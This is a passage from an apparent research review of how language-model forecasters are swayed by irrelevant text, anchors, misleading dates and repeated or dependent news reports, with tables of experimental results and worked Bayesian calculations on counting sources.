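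Averaging also gives too little weight to agreement. Two independent reports that each support 80% should together give odds of 16:1, or 94%, but their average is still 80%.

Averaging does not explain the resets, because a person who averages should go from 80% to 67%, not to 50%. Those participants may have forgotten the earlier clues and judged the latest one by itself. Averaging fits Troutman and Shanteau's smaller shifts better.

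Dilution would raise forecasts of unlikely events. A forecaster at 10% who averages in one neutral article moves to 25%. If 10% was right, the expected Brier score worsens from 0.090 to 0.113. Most events forecasters are asked about do not happen, so an experimenter could easily mistake dilution for a general bias towards "yes", or the reverse. The balanced articles in Lu and Zhang's experiment raised average forecasts by 0.03 to 0.07, which either could explain. To separate them, an experimenter could add the same kind of neutral article to questions with starting forecasts of 10% and 90%. Dilution should raise the low forecasts and lower the high ones.

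Searches found no direct test of dilution in language model forecasters. In the nearest experiment, *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) gave models pairs of incomplete patient records and asked which record already contained enough information to settle a decision. One of the scoring systems it used rates stroke risk, with two points counting as high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so the missing details can't change the answer. A patient with high blood pressure but unknown age and stroke history could have anywhere from one to four points, so that record doesn't settle the decision.

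The researchers then added a short irrelevant sentence, such as one about a drug allergy, to one of the two records. Before this, GPT-5.5 without reasoning chose the wrong record in 34% of pairs. Its error rate rose to 48% when they added the sentence to the settled record and fell to 27% when they added it to the open one. The extra sentence made the model more likely to judge that record the less settled of the two. Claude Opus 4.5 and three Qwen models showed the same pattern.

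Reasoning before answering removed most of this effect. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 made errors in 1.7% of the original pairs and 2.5% of the pairs with an irrelevant sentence, wherever the sentence was. Qwen3.5-27B improved less, and with reasoning on, its error rate still rose from 10% to 21% when the irrelevant sentence was in the settled record. Longer irrelevant passages also still affected Opus 4.5.

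This looks a lot like dilution, since useless text makes conclusive evidence seem less conclusive. However, the models were choosing between two records, not giving probabilities, and a model can find a record less settled yet still make the same forecast from it. The experiment gives some reason to expect less dilution from forecasters that reason at length.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

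Research on distraction in language models mostly began with arithmetic. In 2023, Shi and colleagues added irrelevant information to school maths problems that models could otherwise solve, and accuracy fell substantially. Models have improved greatly since then. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, July 2026) found that irrelevant text now has little effect on the average accuracy of most strong models, but still has large effects on individual questions.

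For their irrelevant text, they generated nonsense strings of three to eight random letters, removed any that resembled common English words, and placed about 10,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) of them before each question. This text can't contain a hint, so any change in the answers must come from something other than evidence. The questions came from four benchmarks, two with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects and two with open questions. Each of the eight models answered every question 20 times without the nonsense and 20 times with it, twice for each of ten different passages. The models ran without reasoning, or with as little as their settings allowed.

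For question i, let Δᵢ be the model's accuracy with the nonsense minus its accuracy without it. The researchers report:

- average change, the mean of Δᵢ over all questions;
- instability, the mean of |Δᵢ|, which ignores whether accuracy rose or fell;
- worst-tail degradation, the average fall among the 10% of questions that suffered most.

Suppose a test has ten questions. Nonsense raises accuracy on one of them by 60 points, lowers it on another by 60, and does not change it on the other eight. The average change is zero, but instability is 12 points and worst-tail degradation is 60.

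The researchers resampled the answers given without nonsense to estimate the noise floor for instability and worst-tail degradation, then subtracted it. The table shows their results, in percentage points, for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Accuracy without nonsense | Average change | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2 | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
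| GPT-5.4 | 81.2 | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0 | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 67.9 | +0.1 | 5.4 | 21.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9 | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.4 | −0.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 81.7 | +2.3 | 5.9 | 17.6 |

GPT-4.1's average accuracy did not change, but its accuracy fell by about 20 points on the worst-affected 10% of questions, so gains on other questions must have offset the loss. The 10% of questions that improved most and the 10% that worsened most accounted for 88% of the total change. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nonsense raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 8.5 points.

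Reading the questions would not have shown which ones were vulnerable. The changes in one model were uncorrelated on average with those in another, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to be affected. A model's own uncertainty predicted the effect slightly better. The nonsense tended to change a model's accuracy more on questions where its answers had varied without the nonsense (a correlation of 0.21), but this uncertainty did not predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

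Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect on forecasts, and longer passages usually had more. The length also affected which forecasts changed. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by ten tokens had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000. A forecast that doesn't change when a short irrelevant article is added may therefore still change when a long one is added.

A news search never returns random letters, so Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tried random web pages, random real tokens, and earlier questions along with the model's answers to them. All three caused instability in GPT-5.4, and the earlier questions caused the most, perhaps because they looked most like the task.

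Reasoning helped here too. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut its worst-tail degradation on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 points to 6.4. GPT-5.4 improved sharply with a low level of reasoning, but going from medium to high did not reduce worst-tail degradation further. Post-training, however, made both models tested for it less stable. On an older benchmark, Gemma 4 12B's worst-tail degradation was 24.5 points before post-training and 40.7 after, even though the post-trained version answered far more questions correctly.

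The experiment scored answers as right or wrong, and the same instability would do more harm in forecasts. Average accuracy stays the same when gains on some questions match losses on others. The Brier score squares the error, so random movements in forecasts make it worse even if they balance out. If irrelevant articles raised half of a system's forecasts by 10 percentage points and lowered the other half by 10, independently of the outcomes, the expected Brier score would get worse by 0.01. That is half the improvement that Halawi and colleagues reported from adding news retrieval to GPT-4.

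### Words that become likelier because they appeared

Some of these effects come from how a language model uses its input. At each step the model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Llama See, Llama Do* that a token scores higher simply because it has already appeared in the text, an effect they call contextual entrainment.

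For example, Niu and colleagues asked a model to complete the sentence "Greece is located on the continent of". If the sentence "Japan is in Asia" came first, "Asia" became more probable. The effect did not depend on meaning, since even a random word such as "Promotion", placed before an unrelated question, became more probable as the answer. Such words usually started with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, which rose by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models tested, GPT-2 XL and four Llama models.

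False statements influenced the answers more than true ones did, which matters when someone plants false reports. Some seemingly distracting text also helped. Llama-3.1-8B completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with "love" or "football", but it answered "Spanish" when the prompt included a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. The added sentence made clear that the answer should be the name of a language, though it gave no information about Argentina.

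*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah et al., 2026) reports that larger models are better at resisting false statements but worse at ignoring random words. The paper tested seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. A false statement, such as "Germany's capital is Munich", raised the score of the false answer by an average of 9.7 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. For a random word, the average rise increased from 0.8 to 2.0. A rise of 2.0 makes a word about seven times as probable relative to a word whose score hasn't changed.

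In the fitted formula E = a·Nᵇ, E is the rise in score and N is the number of parameters. The exponent b was −0.33 for false statements and +0.22 for random words. Doubling a model's size therefore cuts the effect of false statements by about 20% and increases the effect of random words by about 16%. Pythia, a second family of models, gave exponents with the same signs. All of these models were text predictors with no assistant training, and far smaller than today's leading models, so the formula may not hold for current forecasters.

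Entrainment can't fully explain the instability that nonsense causes, because random letter strings share almost nothing with the possible answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes another way irrelevant text interferes. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the score of "Berlin" itself, although the added sentence doesn't suggest any other city.

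They traced part of this to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the point where the model writes its answer. A small group of heads shifted some of their attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence, and the question then supported the right answer less strongly. This resembles the averaging account of dilution, because a head's attention weights add up to one, so irrelevant text can gain weight only if other text loses it. The resemblance may be superficial, since the experiments used simple factual questions rather than tasks that require weighing evidence.

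Stopping about ten of these heads (roughly 1% of the total) from reading the added text restored 57% of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and kept most of the benefit of useful text. Niu and colleagues also reduced entrainment by switching off 3% to 10% of heads, but they had to search for the heads separately for each kind of question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found that separate searches may be unnecessary. In Llama-3.1-8B, one set of 80 heads chosen from a mixture of 19 kinds of question worked about as well as sets chosen for each kind. All these methods require access to a model's internals, so a user of a commercial model has to remove the irrelevant text before the model reads it.

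### The same economy in 2008 and 2030

A date can be relevant to a forecast even when it looks irrelevant. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models three figures about the American economy and asked for a forecast one year ahead. In one example, the date was 15 May 2005, with an interest rate of 3.0%, growth of 3.6% and inflation of 3.5%. They then repeated the request with the same figures but a false date of 15 February 2030. In both versions, they told the model to ignore everything it knew about the world after May 2002, apart from the figures provided.

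If a model followed the instruction, its two sets of forecasts should match. The researchers tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 dates from 2005 to 2025, collecting 100 forecasts for each version of the question. All three models failed this test for interest rates, inflation and growth. The gaps were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, all three made lower forecasts for the real date than for 2030, usually because they took the figures as the start of a recession. Given the figures for May 2021, they forecast higher growth for the real date because they treated the economy as recovering from Covid.

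The date therefore worked as evidence. "November 2008" is very informative to a model trained on text about the crisis, and telling the model to ignore its prior knowledge did not remove the date's influence. The models also failed to comply when the instruction allowed knowledge up to the forecast date. One Qwen3 forecast dated August 2008 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

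Eliseev and Seleznev compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035 to see whether dates matter even when a model knows nothing about them. The differences were mostly much smaller than the gap between the real and fake dates. However, Qwen3 gave different growth forecasts for different months of the year, and some of its other forecasts also varied noticeably with the date. An irrelevant change of date can thus have a small effect, but it explains only a little of that gap.

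An economist who tested these models on 2008 would therefore partly be measuring how well they remembered it.

### Anchoring

An irrelevant number can also pull an estimate towards itself, an effect Tversky and Kahneman called anchoring. In their best-known experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The typical answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) note in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that anchoring often persists even when people are experts, know about the effect or have an incentive to be accurate.

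Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, measured the effect in October and November with 50 factual questions and six model set-ups. Each question came with a number 1.5 times too high or 1.5 times too low. In one version the number came from an unrelated random number generator, and the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source". The strength of the pull is:

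anchoring index = [ln(estimate after the high number) − ln(estimate after the low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)]

An index of 0 means the number had no effect on the estimates, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the numbers did. Tversky and Kahneman's result has an index of 0.31.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small indices for the random numbers, and gpt-oss-120b scored 0.04. The small open model Qwen3-8B scored 0.95. For a question whose right answer was 100, the random numbers were 67 and 150, and Qwen's estimate after seeing 150 would typically be more than twice its estimate after seeing 67.

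The good results probably make strong models look safer for forecasting than they are. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash knew so many of the answers in the trial run that Jhang dropped the planned significance tests for them. A model that knows a river's length has no reason to be moved by a random number, but it can't know the answer to a forecasting question such as whether the dockworkers will strike. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, cite earlier work by two of them in which confident models resisted anchors even when they were wrong, and models with low confidence were easier to move even when they were accurate. This suggests that a forecaster should be most vulnerable to anchors on questions with probabilities near 50%.

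Earlier studies disagree about whether stronger models resist anchors better. In Jhang's review, one study of 11 models found less anchoring in larger and reasoning models, and another found less in reasoning models that negotiated over prices. A third found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they were told to ignore the number or to reason step by step. If some tests asked for facts that the stronger models already knew, that difference in the questions could explain much of the disagreement.

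### Earlier scores as anchors

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested a setting closer to real use, in which a language model grades a text from 0 to 5. They gave eight models the same 20 texts with and without a note saying that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and what score an earlier judge had given it. The score was a random number below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades with the note. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed. The share of texts that Claude passed fell by 22 percentage points.

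The researchers chose the scores at random but didn't tell the models so. The models could therefore reasonably treat a score as evidence and move their grades somewhat towards it. A careful human grader would also look more sceptically at a text that a colleague had failed. The experiment shows that the grades were not independent of one another, but not how much of the movement was a mistake.

The effect may not be ordinary anchoring either. A closer look at GPT-4.1 showed that adding the note changed the probabilities of different grades a great deal, but how low the earlier score was within the failing range mattered much less. With ordinary anchoring, a score of 1 should pull a grade down much further than a score of 3.5. The models may have been reacting mainly to being told that the text had failed before.

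A test with known answers gives clearer evidence of harm. On human-labelled classification data from industry, notes containing a wrong earlier label made the model change 10% of its correct answers and prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made.

### Attempts to remove the bias

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried the obvious remedies, warnings and step-by-step reasoning, on one combination of model and task. Neither reduced the total effect of the earlier score. Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, which cut Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20. Adding this method to a forecasting system without testing it on the particular model would be unwise.

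Owusu and colleagues looked for the bias inside four Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions whose options included the right answer and the anchor. Before each question, they put an irrelevant sentence that was about a slot machine and included the anchor. For comparison, they used a matching sentence with letters in place of the number.

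Within each model, high and low numbers affected the answer through nearly the same connections, so a single repair might work for both. However, the most important connections in a raw model often differed from those in its assistant version, so developers would probably need to find them again after post-training. The study did not test a repair. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adds another reason for caution, because in six small, older models the size of the shift in the answers did not always match the measured contribution of the sentence containing the anchor.

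Removing an irrelevant number from the input is simpler and works for any model. A grading system, for instance, can leave out earlier scores. This is harder in forecasting, because many of the retrieved numbers are useful.

### When the anchor is a market price

Suppose the forecaster of the dock strike reads that the probability on a prediction market is 30%. Seeing this number first will probably pull the forecast towards 30%, much as the wheel of fortune pulled people's estimates. But the price comes from traders who have studied the dispute and lose money if they are wrong. High prices are more common before events that happen than before events that don't, so the price is relevant evidence, with a likelihood ratio other than 1.

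Market prices can be very good evidence. On Lu and Zhang's 500 questions, they had a Brier score of 0.074, while the small open models scored between 0.159 and 0.250, depending on the model, its instructions and whether it had news. Answering 15% every time, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.127, which is better than any of the models.

These scores give a rough idea of how far a forecaster should move towards the price. The system that Lu and Zhang considered their strongest scored 0.184. Suppose its errors and the market's are independent, and neither source is systematically too high or too low. The best blend weights each source in inverse proportion to its average squared distance from the true probability. That distance is unknown, but for the market it can't be more than 0.074, the whole of its Brier score. Even in that extreme case, the system's own forecast would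 deserve a weight of only

0.074 / (0.074 + 0.184) = 29%

If the market is closer to the true probabilities, the system should give its own forecast even less weight. Another reason to trust the system less is that its forecasts averaged 39%, while only 15% of the events happened. It should therefore move at least 71% of the way from its own forecast to the price. A shift that large would look like a severe bias in a test of anchoring, but it would be the right response here.

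The same movement can thus be a mistake or good judgment, depending on where the number came from. Jhang's design offers a way to tell them apart. An experimenter could show a forecaster the figure of 30%, described in one version as a live market price and in another as the output of a random number generator. A good forecaster would move its estimate a long way toward 30% in the first version and leave it unchanged in the second. A forecaster that moved equally far in both would be anchored, while one that moved in neither would pass an ordinary anchoring test despite ignoring some of the best evidence available.

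Last month's market price may be out of date, and the price for a question about a strike at a different port may be irrelevant. But most of the entries in ForecastBench scored significantly worse than the market price they were given, which they could have matched by copying it. Their mistake was moving away from a good number, and a warning about anchoring would correct the opposite mistake.

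## Repeated reports and shared sources

A forecaster that searches the news will often find the same story several times. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. The true share is higher, because the sample left out many of the matching articles. They classified 150 matched pairs, of which 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from newspapers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches.

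In the dock dispute, the word-for-word reprint deserved no weight once the reader had seen the original. Most repetition is harder to judge, because articles that share a source may each add new information.

### Dependence between reports

Two reports are independent if, once the truth is fixed, the content of one doesn't change the probability of the other. *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* describes such sources as unaffected by what other sources report. If A and B are the reports and Y is the truth:

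P(A and B | Y) = P(A | Y) × P(B | Y)

Two independent reports agree more often than chance because both tend to follow the truth. Dependent reports are also wrong together more often than independent ones. Suppose two reporters are each right 65% of the time. If they work independently, both will be wrong about 12% of the time, but if the second copies the first, both will be wrong 35% of the time. The correlation between their errors, written ρ, is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With a correlation of 0.3, both will be wrong about 19% of the time.

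Shared false answers can also help detect copying. *Data Fusion* (2015) proves that, for a fixed number of shared answers, one source is more likely to have copied the other when more of those answers are false. Two newspapers that correctly name the leader of the dockworkers' union could each have asked the union. If both give the same wrong name, one probably took it from the other, or both took it from the same place.

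### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler worked out in 1985 how many independent sources a group of dependent ones is worth. Suppose k analysts each estimate how many containers the port will handle next year. Their errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance, σ², and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ. The error of their average then has the variance

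σ² × [1 + (k−1)ρ] / k

An average of n independent analysts would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

n = k / [1 + (k−1)ρ]

With a correlation of 0.3, three analysts are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 2.7. A group of any size is equivalent to no more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent analysts.

The formula fails if some analysts are better than others or some pairs overlap more than others. It is also only approximate for yes-or-no reports, which matter more to most forecasters. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated the exact answer for a simple yes-or-no case in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. A source judges whether something is true, and three reporters pass on that judgment, each sometimes misreporting it. Every report is right 65% of the time, but the researchers vary how much of the error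 comes from the shared source and how much from the individual reporters.

The table shows what a reader should believe when all three reports agree and the starting probability was 50%.

| Correlation between reports | Source is right (%) | Reporter garbles the source (%) | Correct probability (%) | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 86.5 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74.9 | 19.9 | 74.1 | 1.70 |
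| 0.6 | 68.8 | 10.1 | 68.8 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 65 | 0 | 65 | 1 |

To check the second row, suppose all three reports predict a strike. If a strike is coming, this happens if the source was right and no reporter garbled it (0.749 × 0.801³ = 0.385) or if the source was wrong and all three reporters garbled it (0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.002), for a total probability of 0.387. If no strike is coming, the same reasoning gives 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135. The likelihood ratio is 0.387/0.135, or 2.87, which raises a 50% prior probability of a strike to 74.1%.

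More reports from the same source can only make the reader surer of what the source believes. In the second row the source is right 74.9% of the time, so no number of agreeing reports could justify a higher forecast than that. The formula for normal errors can exceed this limit. It gives 76% for three reports, which is close, but 89% for a very large number.

### Correlation neglect in people

People often treat dependent reports as if they were independent, which economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) by asking people to estimate an unknown number from four computer-generated signals. One group saw the four signals. The other saw the first signal and three averages, each combining the first signal with one of the others. The participants knew how the averages were made, so they could work out the original signals.

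Suppose the signals are 100, 40, 40 and 40, with an average of 55. The second group sees 100, 70, 70 and 70. Somebody who averages these gets 77.5, because the first signal now has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others avoided it. The main difficulty seems to have been noticing the problem, since most participants could do the arithmetic and their estimates improved considerably when the experimenters drew their attention to the original signals.

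When evidence comes as text, people may notice that reports share a source and still not discount them. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil ran four experiments in which people read several articles that agreed. The articles drew either on different primary sources or all on the same one. People were about equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even immediately after saying that agreement between independent sources was more believable.

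Some confidence in the second version is reasonable, since several writers who rely on one source may each have checked it. But the two versions would deserve equal confidence only if the shared source introduced no shared error.

### Copies, rewordings and a note about the source

In a similar experiment, Metales and colleagues asked four language models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, and gave them reports from invented news outlets. The models could not have known anything about these people, and they accepted true claims at nearly the same rates as false ones. The experiment therefore measures how much the reports persuade a model rather than how well it detects false claims. The models accepted almost no claims without a report.

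The table shows the percentage of false claims each model accepted. The note in the last column said that all the reports were reprints of one agency story.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three rewordings | Three copies and the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

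If a model recognised the copies, the second column of figures would match the first. The figures for the two small models are far from matching, and the note made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after a single report, so copies could have little further effect.

Identical copies did not significantly raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate, but three differently worded reports raised it to 100%. Different wording is weak evidence that reports are independent, since anyone can reword an article. Adding a note that these reports were rewrites of one story lowered Pro's rate to 36%, but phi4's and Flash's rates stayed above 95%.

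Pro's score of zero in the last column looks too low, because a reprinted story should still count as one report, and Pro accepted 64% of claims with a single report. Part of the gap comes from having to answer true or false. When Pro could also answer "unsure", it did so for 89% of claims with one report and for all claims with noted copies, so the two cases were much closer than in the table. A wrong note would still do harm, because Pro also rejected every true claim with a note in the true-or-false version.

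The number of outlets also mattered. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when the three copies came from three outlets, but none when they all came from one. With the same change, phi4's acceptance rate fell from 90% to 62%. Both small models accepted fewer claims after ten identical copies than after three. For phi4, the added length doesn't explain this, since three copies mixed in with seven unrelated reports were as persuasive as three alone.

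All four models were well behind the leading ones by the time of the study. The results, especially those for Llama and phi4, are weak evidence about a forecaster built on a current commercial model.

### Paraphrases against separate evidence

Copies may also persuade a model more than new evidence does. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with GroupQA, a set of 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions with web paragraphs arguing each side. For 200 of the questions, Naphade gave models up to ten documents opposing their original answer, which were either separate documents or paraphrases of a single one.

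| Model | Changed its answer: separate documents (%) | Changed its answer: paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

For Llama-3.1-70B, separate documents were more effective than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but paraphrases became more effective as the number grew. The paraphrases' advantage was smaller when Llama had already read one document on each side.

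Repetition may be only part of the explanation. Three quarters of GroupQA's documents count as weak evidence, and some barely address the question. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, and it may have made the argument clearer than the original web page did. A fairer comparison would also have a model rewrite the separate documents. *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024) gives some support to the repetition account. On one set of questions, evidence padded with paraphrases cut the models' tendency to stick with remembered answers by more than half, compared with direct evidence that had the same number of sentences.

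The clearest separation of repetition from the number of sources comes from Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*. They gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. In one example the question might be where a company has its headquarters, with a government agency giving one answer and a social media user another. The models generally favoured the agency. The researchers then strengthened the other side in three ways:

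- The same user's table appeared twice, which shifted the models' average preference by 30 percentage points.
- Two different users each had an identical table, which shifted it by 34 points.
- A single table named both users as its sources, which shifted it by only 6 points.

In the first two versions, every model came to favour the social media answer. The models therefore responded mainly to seeing the table twice. A second user made little difference unless the table appeared again, even though a second user could be a separate witness, unlike a second copy of the table.

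Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer with and without a repeated table, and also instructed it to consider credibility. When a government agency was set against an unnamed source, the combination reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points.

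The models had to answer immediately, without step-by-step reasoning, which may have made them more susceptible. People show a related bias even without time pressure. In the illusory truth effect, which psychologists have studied since 1977, a statement seems more accurate to people who have seen it before.

Repetition can also make models give less weight to other evidence, even when it adds no weight to a false claim. Siboni, Springer and Rostami (2026), in *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning*, gave models all the clues needed for a group decision, including some that every group member had and some that only one member had. When each shared clue appeared eight times, Qwen3-8B's share of correct answers fell from 78% to 70%, and Olmo-3-7B's fell from 67% to 44%. On a set of puzzles, their shares fell from 75% to 25% and from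 54% to 9%, respectively. The models still had every clue, but they apparently gave less weight to those that appeared only once.

### Two papers from one clinical trial

One clinical trial can produce a main paper and several later analyses, and medical reviewers are supposed to count these as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

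One of their cases concerned erenumab, a migraine drug. The researchers first gave the models the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. A later analysis of STRIVE and the main paper from a separate trial, ARISE, both supported the drug. In one request, the researchers asked which of these two papers came from an independent study. In another, they added one of the papers to the evidence and asked for an overall judgment, including whether the new paper was independent corroboration.

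GPT-5.5 picked the independent study in all ten requests for erenumab, and did the same for two other treatments. But when asked to weigh the evidence, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration five times out of five for all three treatments. Qwen3-4B was equally good at picking the independent study, and in some cases it made the same mistake. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were right in only five requests out of ten, the same score a model would get by always choosing the first paper.

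This resembles the behavior of the people who said independent agreement was more believable and then ignored the difference. It also fits the gap Zhang and colleagues found between naming the better source and choosing its answer. However, GPT-5.5's 15 out of 15 comes from only three cases, each repeated five times with the same request.

The researchers scored the models' use of the label "independent corroboration", not their overall strength of belief. A model may properly become more confident after reading a second paper from the same trial, since the paper can contain new information such as longer follow-up, but it is a mistake to count that paper as a second trial.

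For two further treatments, the researchers added trial identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine the evidence by trial. The rate at which it wrongly marked papers as independent fell from four in five to zero, and it still gave the separate trial proper weight. Other models responded less consistently. GPT-5.5 could already identify which papers came from the same trial, so the instruction seems to have made it use that information.

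### Counting each source once

A simpler instruction is to count each source once by using only its earliest report. Shao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 2,976 problems like the one in the earlier table, each with two sources and three reports per source. The models received the starting probability, the reliability of the reports, which reports shared a source and how strongly those reports depended on one another, so each problem had an exact right answer. Every model solved each problem with and without the instruction.

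The rule is exact when all reports from a source are copies, but otherwise it discards evidence. Suppose three reports share a source, such as a news agency, but have independent errors. If all three agree, the correct forecast is 86.5%, but a model that follows the rule forecasts 65%. Its expected Brier score gets worse by the square of the difference, 0.215², or about 0.046. The rule can even move the forecast in the wrong direction. If the first report says no and the next two say yes, the three together are worth one report for yes, but the rule counts one for no.

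The table gives the improvement in expected Brier score from adding the instruction, so a negative figure means the instruction made the forecasts worse.

| Model | Reports from a source err independently | Reports from a source are fully dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.044 | 0.000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.014 | +0.003 |
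| Gemma 3 27B | −0.026 | +0.043 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect without help. When given the instruction, they followed it exactly, so their Brier scores worsened by 0.044, the full loss that the rule causes. That is about a third of the best achievable Brier score on these problems, 0.133.

Without the instruction, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three fully dependent reports, which were effectively copies, the weight of about 2.9 independent ones, when the right weight was 1. The instruction corrected this, but it made Haiku perform worse when the reports carried separate information. It began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. Gemma showed much the same pattern, while the instruction improved the older Qwen2.5-32B at every level of dependence.

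GPT-6 Luna improved for a different reason. It often ignored the reports and repeated the starting probability, and it did this less often after the instruction. When the rule called for an answer other than the starting probability, Luna almost never gave it, so the gain didn't come from counting sources correctly. Its gain was clearly above zero only when the errors were independent.

A gentler note avoided most of the harm. It said that copies add nothing, that the value of further original reports depends on how they were produced, and that the model should avoid giving them too much or too little weight. Across the four commercial models, the largest loss from this note was 0.0002. But Haiku gained only 0.003 from the note, compared with 0.030 from the strict rule.

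These problems supplied facts that a news forecaster rarely has. When the researchers described the dependence in words and withheld some of the numbers, Opus matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 problems and Sol in 435. Both had matched it in all 998 before. The study therefore shows that the best models can do the calculation, but not whether they would notice that three articles about the dock dispute rely on one union official.

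Shao and colleagues also summarise *Copies or Sources?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, October 2026), which compared models' answers with the exact answer for independent sensors. Adding statements about sources could reduce the models' response to genuinely distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. That is only 1 to 3 percentage points from a forecast of 50%, but it is the same kind of error as in the count-once experiment.

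### Removing copies before the model reads them

If a model can't discount copies of a report, the system around it can remove them. Metales and colleagues inserted true and false claims into real news articles and compared a model given every report with one given a single report from each group of copies. For phi4, removing the copies cut the share of false claims accepted from 57% to 9%, but also lowered acceptance of true claims by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The 9% figure overstates how well the method works, since the researchers had used the same software to find the groups of copies and later to remove them.

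The researchers' text-comparison filter caught none of 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. A second test checks the names, dates and numbers in an article and classifies it as a copy if fewer than 40% of them are new. This test caught 91% of the reworded articles and reduced phi4's acceptance of reworded false claims from 67% to 14%.

Journalists' rewrites of agency stories are harder to detect, because the reporter usually adds a local name or figure. The test detected only 17% of articles that shared a source in this way. A system like ForecastGym, which merges near-duplicates, would probably miss many of them too.

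A filter that caught more of them would bring back the problem with counting once. An article based on an agency story may also contain a new interview with the port's manager, which would be lost if the filter deleted the article. A better system would keep the new material and record where the rest came from, much as the medical instruction was to keep both papers but group them by trial.

### Agreement between forecasters

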